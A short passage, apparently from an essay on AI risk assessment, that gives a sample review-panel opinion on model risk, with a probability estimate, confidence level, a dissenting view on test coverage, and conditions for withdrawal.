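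That opinion might read: "We think the risk from these models is low, by which we mean less than a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next year. We are about 80% confident that another team with our access would agree. One of our five reviewers thinks the risk is higher, because she doubts that the company's tests bring out the models' full abilities. We would withdraw this opinion if a model carried out a large research project without human help, and it otherwise lapses after six months."
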